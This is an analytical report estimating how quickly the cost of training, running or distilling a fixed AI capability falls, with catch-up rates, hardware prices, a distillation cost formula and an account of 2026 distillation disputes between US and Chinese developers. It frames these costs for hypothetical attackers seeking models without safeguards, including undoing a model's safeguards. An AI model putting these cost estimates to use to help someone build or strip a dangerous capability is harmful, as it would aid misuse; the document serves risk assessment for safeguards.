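### Catch-up progress

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean two things. The first is how much new methods improve the leading models. Estimating this requires guessing about something that never happened, such as how well the methods of 2020 would have worked with the compute of 2025. The second, catch-up progress, is how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing achievement falls. Anyone can measure this from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute.

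Catch-up progress could well be faster. A follower knows the goal is reachable, may have read how others reached it, and can use existing models to write training data.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures this rate directly. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The author combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. For each score threshold, from 5 to 60, the author identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A straight line fitted through those models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed to reach that score fell.

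Most of the rates fell between 5 and 30 a year, but they ranged from 2 to about 30,000. The median was 16. The average, weighted by how trustworthy each threshold seemed to the author, was 57, which is rounded to 60 in the title.

A single threshold accounts for much of the gap between 16 and 57. The rate of 30,000 is for a score of 45, where the record starts in February 2025 with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less, although training methods had not improved tenfold in that week. If we drop this threshold and keep the other weights, the average falls from 57 to about 25.

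Taking other research into account, the author expected catch-up progress of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, and didn't adopt either headline figure as a forecast.

As a check, the author compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests. A tenfold fall in that time equals about 40-fold a year. One pair of models proves little, but it shows that falls much faster than 3-fold a year can happen between actual models, as well as in statistical estimates.

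### What the critics dispute

One critic argued that wasteful models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B had produced the result. The author reran the analysis without them and got a median of 16 again and a weighted average of 44. The critic agreed that this objection was wrong, but still thought a method with such widely varying answers couldn't be reliable. An appendix to the Rosetta Stone paper supports that caution. Its researchers tried almost the same method on their own scale, found rates from 2 to 400 with a median of about 10, and judged the method too unreliable for the main text.

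Another objection is that newer models may only look more capable. Developers increasingly train for the best-known tests, and questions from old tests leak into later models' training data. Either could raise a small new model's score without giving it the abilities of the large old model it appears to match. The author agreed that both are important limitations. They matter even more for estimating misuse, because an attacker needs the model to do a task that no public test includes.

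The hardest objection to settle concerns reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. They perform better for the same amount of pretraining but cost more to run. Critics said this moves part of the cost from training to use, so counting only training compute exaggerates the saving. The author replied that reasoning is an algorithmic advance like any other, and that running costs are small compared with what many attackers can spend. In one study, finding a working software exploit with a language model cost about $24.

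The author is probably right about running costs for most attackers, and those costs are falling quickly too. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of answering a difficult science question at a fixed level of accuracy fell from 30 cents with OpenAI's o3 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. However, the arrival of reasoning was a large, sudden improvement. Epoch AI found that on some benchmarks it was as big an improvement as the Transformer, the network design behind all modern language models. A trend measured across such a jump will overestimate how fast costs fall in the following years unless there is another jump.

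The two sides' predictions were closer than their arguments suggest. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The MIRI author predicted that a year later someone would match its score with a twentieth of that compute, and the critic predicted about a thirteenth. The critic expected the index to overstate real catch-up progress, but agreed that 3-fold was too low.

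### How much comes from better algorithms

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, challenges even the lower estimates. Excluding the Transformer and a correction to how developers chose model size, it estimates that better core learning algorithms have produced less than a 10-fold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. On this view, the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact, because the benefit of the Transformer grows with the size of the training run and the statistics count that growth as new progress.

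The essay also disputes a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithms were improving about 4-fold a year in 2025. That rate would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which the essay considers implausible. It suggests that Amodei counted some hardware gains twice, for example by treating the work needed to keep more chips busy as an algorithmic gain. But Amodei may have meant only the recent rate, and the essay's author reports having no experience training language models.

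The essay's most useful evidence for an attacker's budget is the fall in the price of matching GPT-2. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, an open project called nanochat matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The price fell 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. The essay tentatively attributes a 6-fold fall to cheaper hardware, 8-fold to better data, 5-fold to better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold to engineering optimisations. Excluding cheaper hardware, the fall is about 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

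An experiment from September 2026 gives almost the same estimate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 FLOP of training compute, newer data cut the compute needed to reach a given test score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold, or again 1.9-fold a year.

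Public savings help an attacker about as much whether they come from data or from algorithms. A filtered collection of web text is as easy to download as an improved training program. But companies can keep the material they pay experts to write private. The essay therefore changes the explanation for the fall in price more than its estimated size, except where the gain depends on private data.

### The rate an attacker faces

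Catch-up progress is the quantity that matters for an attacker, but the other measures are still useful as checks.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Score on easy tests, very small models | 1.9-fold | not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Error in predicting text | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | Combined test score | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
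| Ho and colleagues (2025), most efficient models | Combined test score | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI, median | Average test score | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Average test score | 57-fold | 2 to 30,000 |
| MIRI, author's expectation | Any existing capability | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The 2.7-fold figure is probably too low for a follower who can also copy post-training methods, and the 57-fold figure depends too much on one threshold. MIRI's median is better, but several of the rates behind it cover less than eight months. If followers make their largest savings soon after a breakthrough, rates measured over such short periods can overstate how quickly training gets cheaper.

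There is some evidence that cost declines slow over time. Roodman and Bye found that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors arrive. Training costs involve no such markup, so their decline may slow less. Even so, anyone planning for several years of protection shouldn't assume that the first year's rate will continue.

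The best long record in MIRI's data is the one for a score of 20. It begins in March 2023 with GPT-4, which scored 21.5 and so had only just passed the threshold, and it ends in July 2025. Over those 28 months the fitted rate was about 9-fold a year, which means that the compute needed to match that score fell roughly 150-fold. (The records for lower scores also begin with GPT-4, but weaker models that are missing from the data had probably reached some of those scores earlier and with less compute.)

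A reasonable central estimate is therefore that the cost of training a fixed capability falls about 10-fold a year. This is close to the 9-fold rate for the most efficient models, the long record that starts with GPT-4 and the critic's forecast of 13-fold. All three rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates, so they aren't independent confirmations. Reasonable slow and fast cases are 3-fold and 20-fold a year. For very small training runs, even 3-fold may be too fast, given the two results near 2-fold.

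All these figures come from companies with skilled staff, so they show how little compute a competent follower would need. An amateur might waste much of that compute and so need more.

### Evidence from 2026

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed unusual detail about its training efficiency. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities over the past few years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than that in a single training run. But compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it to run experiments and generate training data.

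backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion thread about the announcement, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" allows for the possibility that the largest Claude models used more.

Training with 10^26 FLOP would cost about $150 million at the price and speed of the Deep Ignorance training runs, where 3.14 × 10^22 FLOP cost $47,000. That is far more than either example attacker could spend. If the cost fell 10-fold a year, it would be about $1.5 million after two years and $150,000 after three, not counting savings from cheaper chips. But to get these savings, the attacker would need to know Anthropic's methods or equally good ones, and Anthropic doesn't publish its methods in full.

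The announcement also casts doubt on the data behind the other estimates. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. If outside estimates are too high mainly for recent models, those models are more efficient than they appear, and progress is faster than measured. If the estimates for older models are also too high, the errors partly cancel.

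Companies can measure their own progress more precisely. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how they probably do it. They estimate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model, then divide by the compute this year's model used. To use invented numbers, if the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP and the new model took 3 × 10^25, the gain is about 3-fold. Davidson has heard rumours of 10-fold gains a year and guesses they come from this kind of calculation, which overstates the gain for anyone who isn't also training larger models.

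It is harder to tell whether progress is speeding up. McCandlish expects it to accelerate as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms. The clearest sign of a change comes from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which found that the pretraining error of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also lower this error, so the speed-up is not a direct measure of algorithmic progress. 机器之心 adds that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not accelerate as much.

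AP (2026) reported that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research from the inside and concluded that the company was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. If that meant algorithmic progress was also twice as fast, two years of gains would fit into one, and the yearly factor would be squared, for example from 10-fold to 100-fold.

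Outsiders can't check most of the evidence on how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper to train. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The cause is also disputed. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute to test their ideas. Counting that extra compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half.

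A different explanation is that Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. It comes from a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running discussion thread, where nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits the 2024 part of this account. It reports that the best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared.

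If nostalgebraist is right, the speed-up is a one-time jump that the catch-up data from 2024 and 2025 already partly reflect, and 10-fold a year remains a sensible central estimate. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the rate could keep rising. Even then, an attacker would benefit only as the new methods spread. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and the same secrecy slows attackers. Therefore, 100-fold a year is better as a stress test for a safeguard than as a forecast, unless the methods leak or public developers start to show similar gains.

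## Adjusting the rate for small budgets and hardware prices

The central estimate, a 10-fold fall each year, comes from models that companies trained with a lot of compute. An attacker with $10,000 can't train anything that large, and a method that saves a company 90% of its compute may save a small user much less. The estimate is also in operations, not dollars, so it leaves out changes in chip prices.

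### Savings that grow with the training run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether better methods save the same share of compute in small runs as in large ones. They compare two methods with a function they call the compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs

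C ÷ f(C)

Most earlier estimates treated f(C) as a constant. If it is always 3, the new method needs a third of the old method's compute at any scale. But if f(C) grows with C, a rate measured on large models will be too fast for small ones.

The researchers began with ablations, in which they removed one improvement at a time from a modern model with only 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it then needed. Each removal raised the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The factor was 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word order, for example, and 1.17 for a newer activation function.

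The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them suggests that a modern Transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older design it replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping one part at a time therefore makes each part look more valuable than it is.

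Next they trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best result at each level of compute:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

L is again the error in predicting text, 1.9 is the unavoidable part, and A and α are constants for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two errors equal makes f(C) proportional to C^(1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093), or about C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in the compute an LSTM would need nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. A Transformer without four of its later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, so those improvements help about equally at every scale.

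At the smallest scale, about 10^15 FLOP, the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers combined this with published estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. This gave a total gain of 76-fold between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated 22,000-fold for the same period. Over eleven years, 76-fold is about 1.5-fold a year and 22,000-fold is about 2.5-fold.

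Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute budgets, to see whether scale could explain the gap. The total gain rose to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Most of it came from the Transformer, and some came from correcting how developers divide compute between model size and training text.

That number is very uncertain. When the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises an earlier version of the paper for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The LSTMs may also have done badly partly because few people have worked out how to tune large ones. The evidence that the advantage grows is stronger, since the growth already appears within the range the team measured.

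### Which scale matters to an attacker

A small budget in these experiments is much smaller than a small budget for an attacker. At $3 per chip-hour and the speed of the Deep Ignorance training runs, 10^18 FLOP costs about $1.50. The attacker with $10,000 can buy nearly 7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is much closer to the 2023 budgets than to anything Gundlach and colleagues trained.

The saving depends on how much compute the old method needed to reach the dangerous capability (C in the formula), not on the attacker's budget. On the fitted curves, switching from an LSTM to a Transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 26 for a result that took the LSTM 10^18 FLOP, and by a factor of more than 300 for one that would have taken it 10^22 FLOP, if the extrapolation holds. An attacker with a small budget gets the larger saving too, provided they can afford the compute that is still required.

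Slow progress at small scale therefore does more to protect against misuse of weak capabilities than of strong ones. Even for weak capabilities the protection is small, because they are already cheap. A training run the size of AlphaFold's, at 10^20 FLOP, would cost about $150, which both example attackers can afford now.

A second result in the paper matters more for strong capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2-fold. The methods don't change during those years, so the apparent progress comes only from training bigger models. A capability that developers first reach with today's methods will get cheaper only if someone finds better methods or data afterwards.

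This is a reason to distrust rates from trends fitted to models of growing size. It is a weaker objection to the catch-up records, which hold the score fixed. Those records also include better data and post-training and extend past 2023, none of which is true of the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

When Patel and Han changed data and training recipes together, the gain was only 1.57-fold a year, less than the 1.9-fold that comes from multiplying the two separate gains. The joint figure is better because it doesn't require assuming that the gains multiply. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the scaling experiments, estimates 1.6-fold a year at the scale of GPT-2, or about 2.2-fold including better data and better use of it.

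Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a faster rate for small runs, with efficiency doubling every 13 months, or growing 1.9-fold a year. The rate differs from the dark energy essay's mostly because the two sources spread the same gain over different periods. The earlier version of the paper estimated that methods had become 155 times as efficient at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought spreads that gain over 2017 to 2025, while the dark energy essay spreads it over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58-fold a year.

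Newer methods may depend on scale even more than the Transformer does. Forethought cites one study in which mixture-of-experts models were 7 times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10^22 FLOP and another in which they were 20 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP. In both, the gains grew with scale. Reinforcement learning probably works badly on models below a certain size, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task for training to reward its successes, but nobody has measured this cleanly. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text, by contrast, matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare.

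### The price of an operation

Chips have improved more steadily than algorithms. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or about 1.4-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses a later estimate of 30% a year. It treats this as a 30% fall in cost, which means a dollar buys 1.43 times as much computing power each year. But the title of the work it cites describes a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which is a factor of only 1.3. A range of 1.3 to 1.4 covers the trend well enough.

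Rental prices can move differently. According to the dark energy essay, Google charged $8 an hour in 2019 for a TPU v3 device, the kind OpenAI used for GPT-2. In 2024, the cloud company Lambda charged $3.44 an hour for an H100, which is almost five times as fast. The price per operation therefore fell 11-fold in five years, or 1.6-fold a year. However, the comparison uses peak speeds, and real training falls short of them by different amounts on different chips.

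The gain came from moving to a new chip, while rent on the same chip seems to have changed little. Andrej Karpathy, who created nanochat, said its $73 run in January 2026 took 3.04 hours on eight H100s (quoted in Willison, 2026). That works out at $3 per chip-hour, about an eighth less than Lambda's price in 2024. Neither figure is a market average, and Karpathy's looks like an assumed round number. An attacker who rents the same model of chip year after year may therefore miss most of the gain from the hardware trend.

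A shortage of chips, or of the memory they need, could even raise chip rental prices for a while. If rental prices doubled and chips stopped improving, algorithmic progress of 10-fold a year would bring the cost of a fixed capability back to its old level in less than four months. At 1.5-fold a year, this would take about 20 months. A temporary shortage would therefore only briefly delay an attacker who wants a strong capability.

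A permanent end to hardware progress would matter more, but still not much for strong capabilities. Over three years, better algorithms alone would cut the cost 1,000-fold, compared with about 2,500-fold if chips improved as well. The prices above don't suggest such an end, although two quotes for one chip aren't enough to rule it out.

### What the same result has cost over time

The most direct check on all these rates is to look at what people have paid for the same result in different years.

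| Result | Earlier cost | Later cost | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 93% on ImageNet | over $1,000 (2017) | $5 (2021) | at least 3.8-fold |
| Language model at GPT-3's level | at least $4.6 million (2020) | a tenth of that (2022) | 3.2-fold |
| Language model at GPT-2's level | $43,000 (2019) | $73 (January 2026) | 2.5-fold |
| NanoGPT speedrun, at $3 per chip-hour | $18 (May 2024) | $0.54 (May 2026) | 5.8-fold |

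All rows but the last include the effect of cheaper hardware. For ImageNet, Pilz and colleagues report that the compute needed for 93% accuracy halved every nine months, which is a 2.5-fold reduction a year. Multiplying by 1.4 for cheaper hardware gives 3.5-fold, close to the observed 3.8-fold.

The GPT-3 figures are rougher. The $4.6 million is an outside estimate of what the computing would have cost in the cloud, and the tenfold saving is a claim by the company Mosaic about its own training service. Epoch AI separately compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The comparison implies algorithmic progress of 2- to 5-fold a year.

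By March 2026, nanochat had cut the time needed to train GPT-2 to 2.02 hours, or about $48, mainly by switching to a different collection of text. The cost has fallen about 2.6-fold a year since 2019, and hardware has played a large part. The dark energy essay estimates that between 2019 and 2024, when Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 for $672, the cost per operation fell about 10-fold, while the number of operations fell only about 3-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a smaller hardware gain, 6-fold over the full seven years. By either estimate, hardware accounts for a much bigger share of the saving for GPT-2 than it would for a capability whose compute needs fall 10-fold a year.

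The speedrun looks like an exception. It is a public contest to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed error in predicting text, as fast as possible, on eight H100s. The hardware and the data stay the same, so only better methods can reduce the time. The time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to 81.2 seconds in May 2026, a record described in *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026).

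But much of that was catching up. METR found that the early records mostly used techniques imported or adapted from elsewhere. From January 2025, when contributors began to rely more on their own ideas, to April 2026, the time fell by 57%, or about 2-fold a year. Some of the later tricks probably work only for this model and this target.

The speedrun suggests that an attacker who starts with an outdated recipe and copies published improvements can save a lot at once, but then has to wait for new ideas. Those ideas can be expensive to find. METR estimates that the speedrun took very roughly 1,650 hours of human work, worth about $250,000, yet anyone can use the resulting recipe for free. A dangerous capability without a public contest may not attract the same effort, though it will still benefit from general improvements.

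Taken at face value, these histories show costs falling much more slowly than 10-fold a year, even with cheaper hardware included. Three of the four concern results that now cost less than $100, and the scaling experiments would predict slow progress at budgets that small. The GPT-3 case is harder to reconcile with the high estimate, because GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train. However, that case covers a period before reasoning models, and the saving is for the same kind of model, without the later post-training that lets small models match large ones on tests.

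I would therefore vary the rate with the compute first used to reach the capability, then multiply it by 1.35 to account for hardware prices. The result is the annual cost decline, *r*.

| Compute first needed | Cost at $3 per chip-hour | Algorithmic progress per year | Annual cost decline, *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^20 FLOP | up to $150 | 1.5- to 2-fold | 2 to 3 |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | $15,000 to $150,000 | 3-fold | 4 |
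| 10^24 FLOP or more | $1.5 million or more | 10-fold | 13 |

The middle row is a judgement based on the extrapolated 2.1-fold, with some allowance for data and post-training, and it falls within Epoch AI's range of 2- to 5-fold. The bottom row is based on the catch-up records and is the least certain. Its *r* would be 4 in the slow case (3-fold) and 27 in the fast case (20-fold). Even with the evidence on scale taken into account, Epoch AI's newsletter gives a guess of 10-fold a year for all training compute, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

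### When the attacker only has to run a model

Attackers who can get a suitable model without safeguards don't need to train one, so they pay only to run it. Gundlach and colleagues (2026) estimated how fast the cost of running a model falls for a given test score. They multiplied the lowest available prices per token from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on the test. The number of tokens matters because a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive per answer.

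For the models that offered the best value at their release, the price fell 5.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 11.7-fold a year (5.3 to 25.9) on competition mathematics. The average fall was similar on a test of software repair, but there were so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall.

Part of this price decline comes from competition between sellers, which does not help an attacker who runs the model on rented chips. To exclude this effect, Gundlach and colleagues (2026) looked only at open-weight models, which sell for close to what they cost to run because any company can host them. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and the mathematics tests. Dividing by the improvement in hardware leaves about 3-fold a year from better algorithms, counting better data and distillation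 as algorithmic improvements.

That result covers only the open-weight models offering the best value. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year. The higher figure is more relevant because an attacker can choose the best-value models, but it doesn't describe the typical model.

As with training, strong capabilities got cheaper faster than weak ones. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The faster rate is closer to the initial 75-fold that Roodman and Bye found for newly reached levels of performance, and it may similarly slow as those levels age.

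These savings come mostly from switching models. If an attacker has paid to undo the safeguard on one model, that model stays the same size, so running it gets cheaper mainly through cheaper hardware and better software. To get the rest of the saving, the attacker needs a newer, smaller model with the same capability, which may have its own safeguards. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts the 3-fold rate and attributes most of it to distillation.

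## Adding distillation as a cheaper route

An attacker can also use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. The price of distillation depends less on the general trend in training costs than on which answers the attacker can get from the better model and what they cost.

### Why a student needs less training

Most text on the internet gives conclusions without the reasoning behind them, and little of it is relevant to any given task. A teacher model can write out full solutions to the problems its student should learn to solve, so the student learns more from each token.

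The saving is larger still for reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts at a problem, but failed attempts use compute too, and the reward for a success doesn't identify which steps mattered. A student model skips this trial and error by copying solutions the teacher has already found.

Someone who holds the teacher's weights can get even more out of each example. At every point in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the student can learn to match all of these probabilities by minimising

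L = sum over all tokens x of p_T(x) × log(p_T(x) ÷ p_S(x))

Here *p_T* is the teacher's probability and *p_S* is the student's, and *L* is zero when the two agree everywhere. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 70% and another 25%, the student learns about both, whereas ordinary text shows only the word the writer chose. Customers of a commercial model usually receive only the finished text, so an attacker would normally not have these probabilities.

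In its 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning by training the same 32-billion-parameter base model each way. The version trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning solved 47% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. The distilled version, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared mostly with R1, solved 73%, compared with 80% for R1 itself.

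The cost of training the student doesn't include the cost of training R1, so distillation can be cheaper than the algorithmic trend predicts. When a stronger teacher appears, the cost of reproducing its abilities can drop at once, even if training methods haven't improved. Multiplying the annual cost decline by a further factor for distillation would count some of its effect twice, because the catch-up records behind the 10-fold estimate already include distilled models. It is safer to estimate the cost of distillation separately.

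### What distillation has cost

The best-documented cheap student models date from 2023 and early 2025, so their prices are historical. In 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford made Alpaca by fine-tuning a downloadable model on answers from an OpenAI model. They paid less than $500 for the answers and less than $100 for the training. In 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues made s1, a reasoning model, with about seven H100 chip-hours of training, or $21 at $3 per chip-hour. They trained it on 1,000 examples chosen from a pool of 59,000, and the $21 doesn't include the cost of building that pool.

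In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged a model's weights and then used distillation to repair them. Their main purpose was defensive, but the experiment also shows how much a small amount of distillation can restore.

| Student | Teacher | Examples | Parameters | Cost | How close it came |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | 52,000 | 7 billion | under $600 | Level with its teacher in a small blind comparison, but more prone to invent facts |
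| s1 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 32 billion | $21 for training | 57% on competition mathematics (teacher 60%); 60% on hard science questions (OpenAI's o1-preview 73%) |
| R1 student | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 32 billion | about $1,200 per pass through the data, if examples average 5,000 tokens | 73% on competition mathematics (teacher 80%); 62% on hard science questions (teacher 72%) |
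| Repaired Gemma-2-2B | A copy of Gemma-2-2B after unlearning | 300 million tokens | 2 billion | about $21 | 49% on a general knowledge test (original 55%) |

The students came closer in mathematics, which depends mostly on method, than in science, which also requires knowing facts. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues had found a starker contrast in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human judges rated students trained on ChatGPT's answers as competitive with ChatGPT, but the students had picked up its style more than its knowledge and gained little or nothing on tasks that the examples didn't cover.

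All these students also started from weights that somebody else had paid to pretrain. When Lee and colleagues shrank Gemma-2-2B's weights by 25% and then distilled on 300 million tokens, the model recovered most of its general knowledge. When they shrank the weights by 35%, it reached only 37% on the test, and at 60% it scored 25%, no better than guessing. That amount of distillation could repair light damage but couldn't replace the two trillion tokens of pretraining.

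To estimate the price today, suppose an attacker wants *N* examples of *T* tokens each for a student with *P* parameters:

cost = N × T × q + 6 × P × N × T × c

Here *q* is the teacher's price per token of output and *c* is the price of one FLOP. With 100,000 examples of 5,000 tokens and an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the answers cost $12,500. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them for one pass costs about $150 at the compute price used for the earlier estimates, so the answers cost more than 80 times as much as the training. The attacker with $10,000 could afford nearly 80,000 examples, and the attacker with $1 million almost 8 million.

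Nearly all the cost of distillation is for the teacher's answers, so this route gets cheaper as models get cheaper to run. The price of running the best-value open-weight models has been falling about 4.6-fold a year. An attacker who runs a downloadable teacher on rented chips may pay much less than $25 per million tokens from the start.

### The disputes of 2026

In 2026 the leading American developers accused others of distilling their models on a large scale. In February OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in a memo that DeepSeek was using outputs from American models to train its next model. OpenAI called this part of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). The News reported that DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters.

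Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models' abilities and said it had disabled the accounts involved. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

Anthropic gave the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), it accused seven companies.

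| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
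| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total given | |
| SenseTime | not accused | no total given | |

These totals are larger than the training sets they produced. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, according to Anthropic, and Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the answers. The reports don't give costs. If each of Alibaba's 151 million answers had 2,000 tokens, at $25 per million tokens, they would have cost about $7.5 million at full price. That is a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop a leading system from scratch, though Alibaba also had to pay to train its own models.

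The accused companies mostly said nothing. None of the three named in February had replied when TechInformed published its account. Alibaba, which Anthropic had first accused in a June letter to US lawmakers, did not respond to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, the former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry.

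The US government took the developers' side but did little at first. ASIS International reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, warned in an April memo that distilled products could appear to match the originals on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, found the memo's remedies weak because Kratsios promised only to "explore" ways of holding foreign companies accountable. Uren also notes that the government had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid a confrontation with Beijing.

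In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained by distillation.

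China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the allegations were groundless and that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

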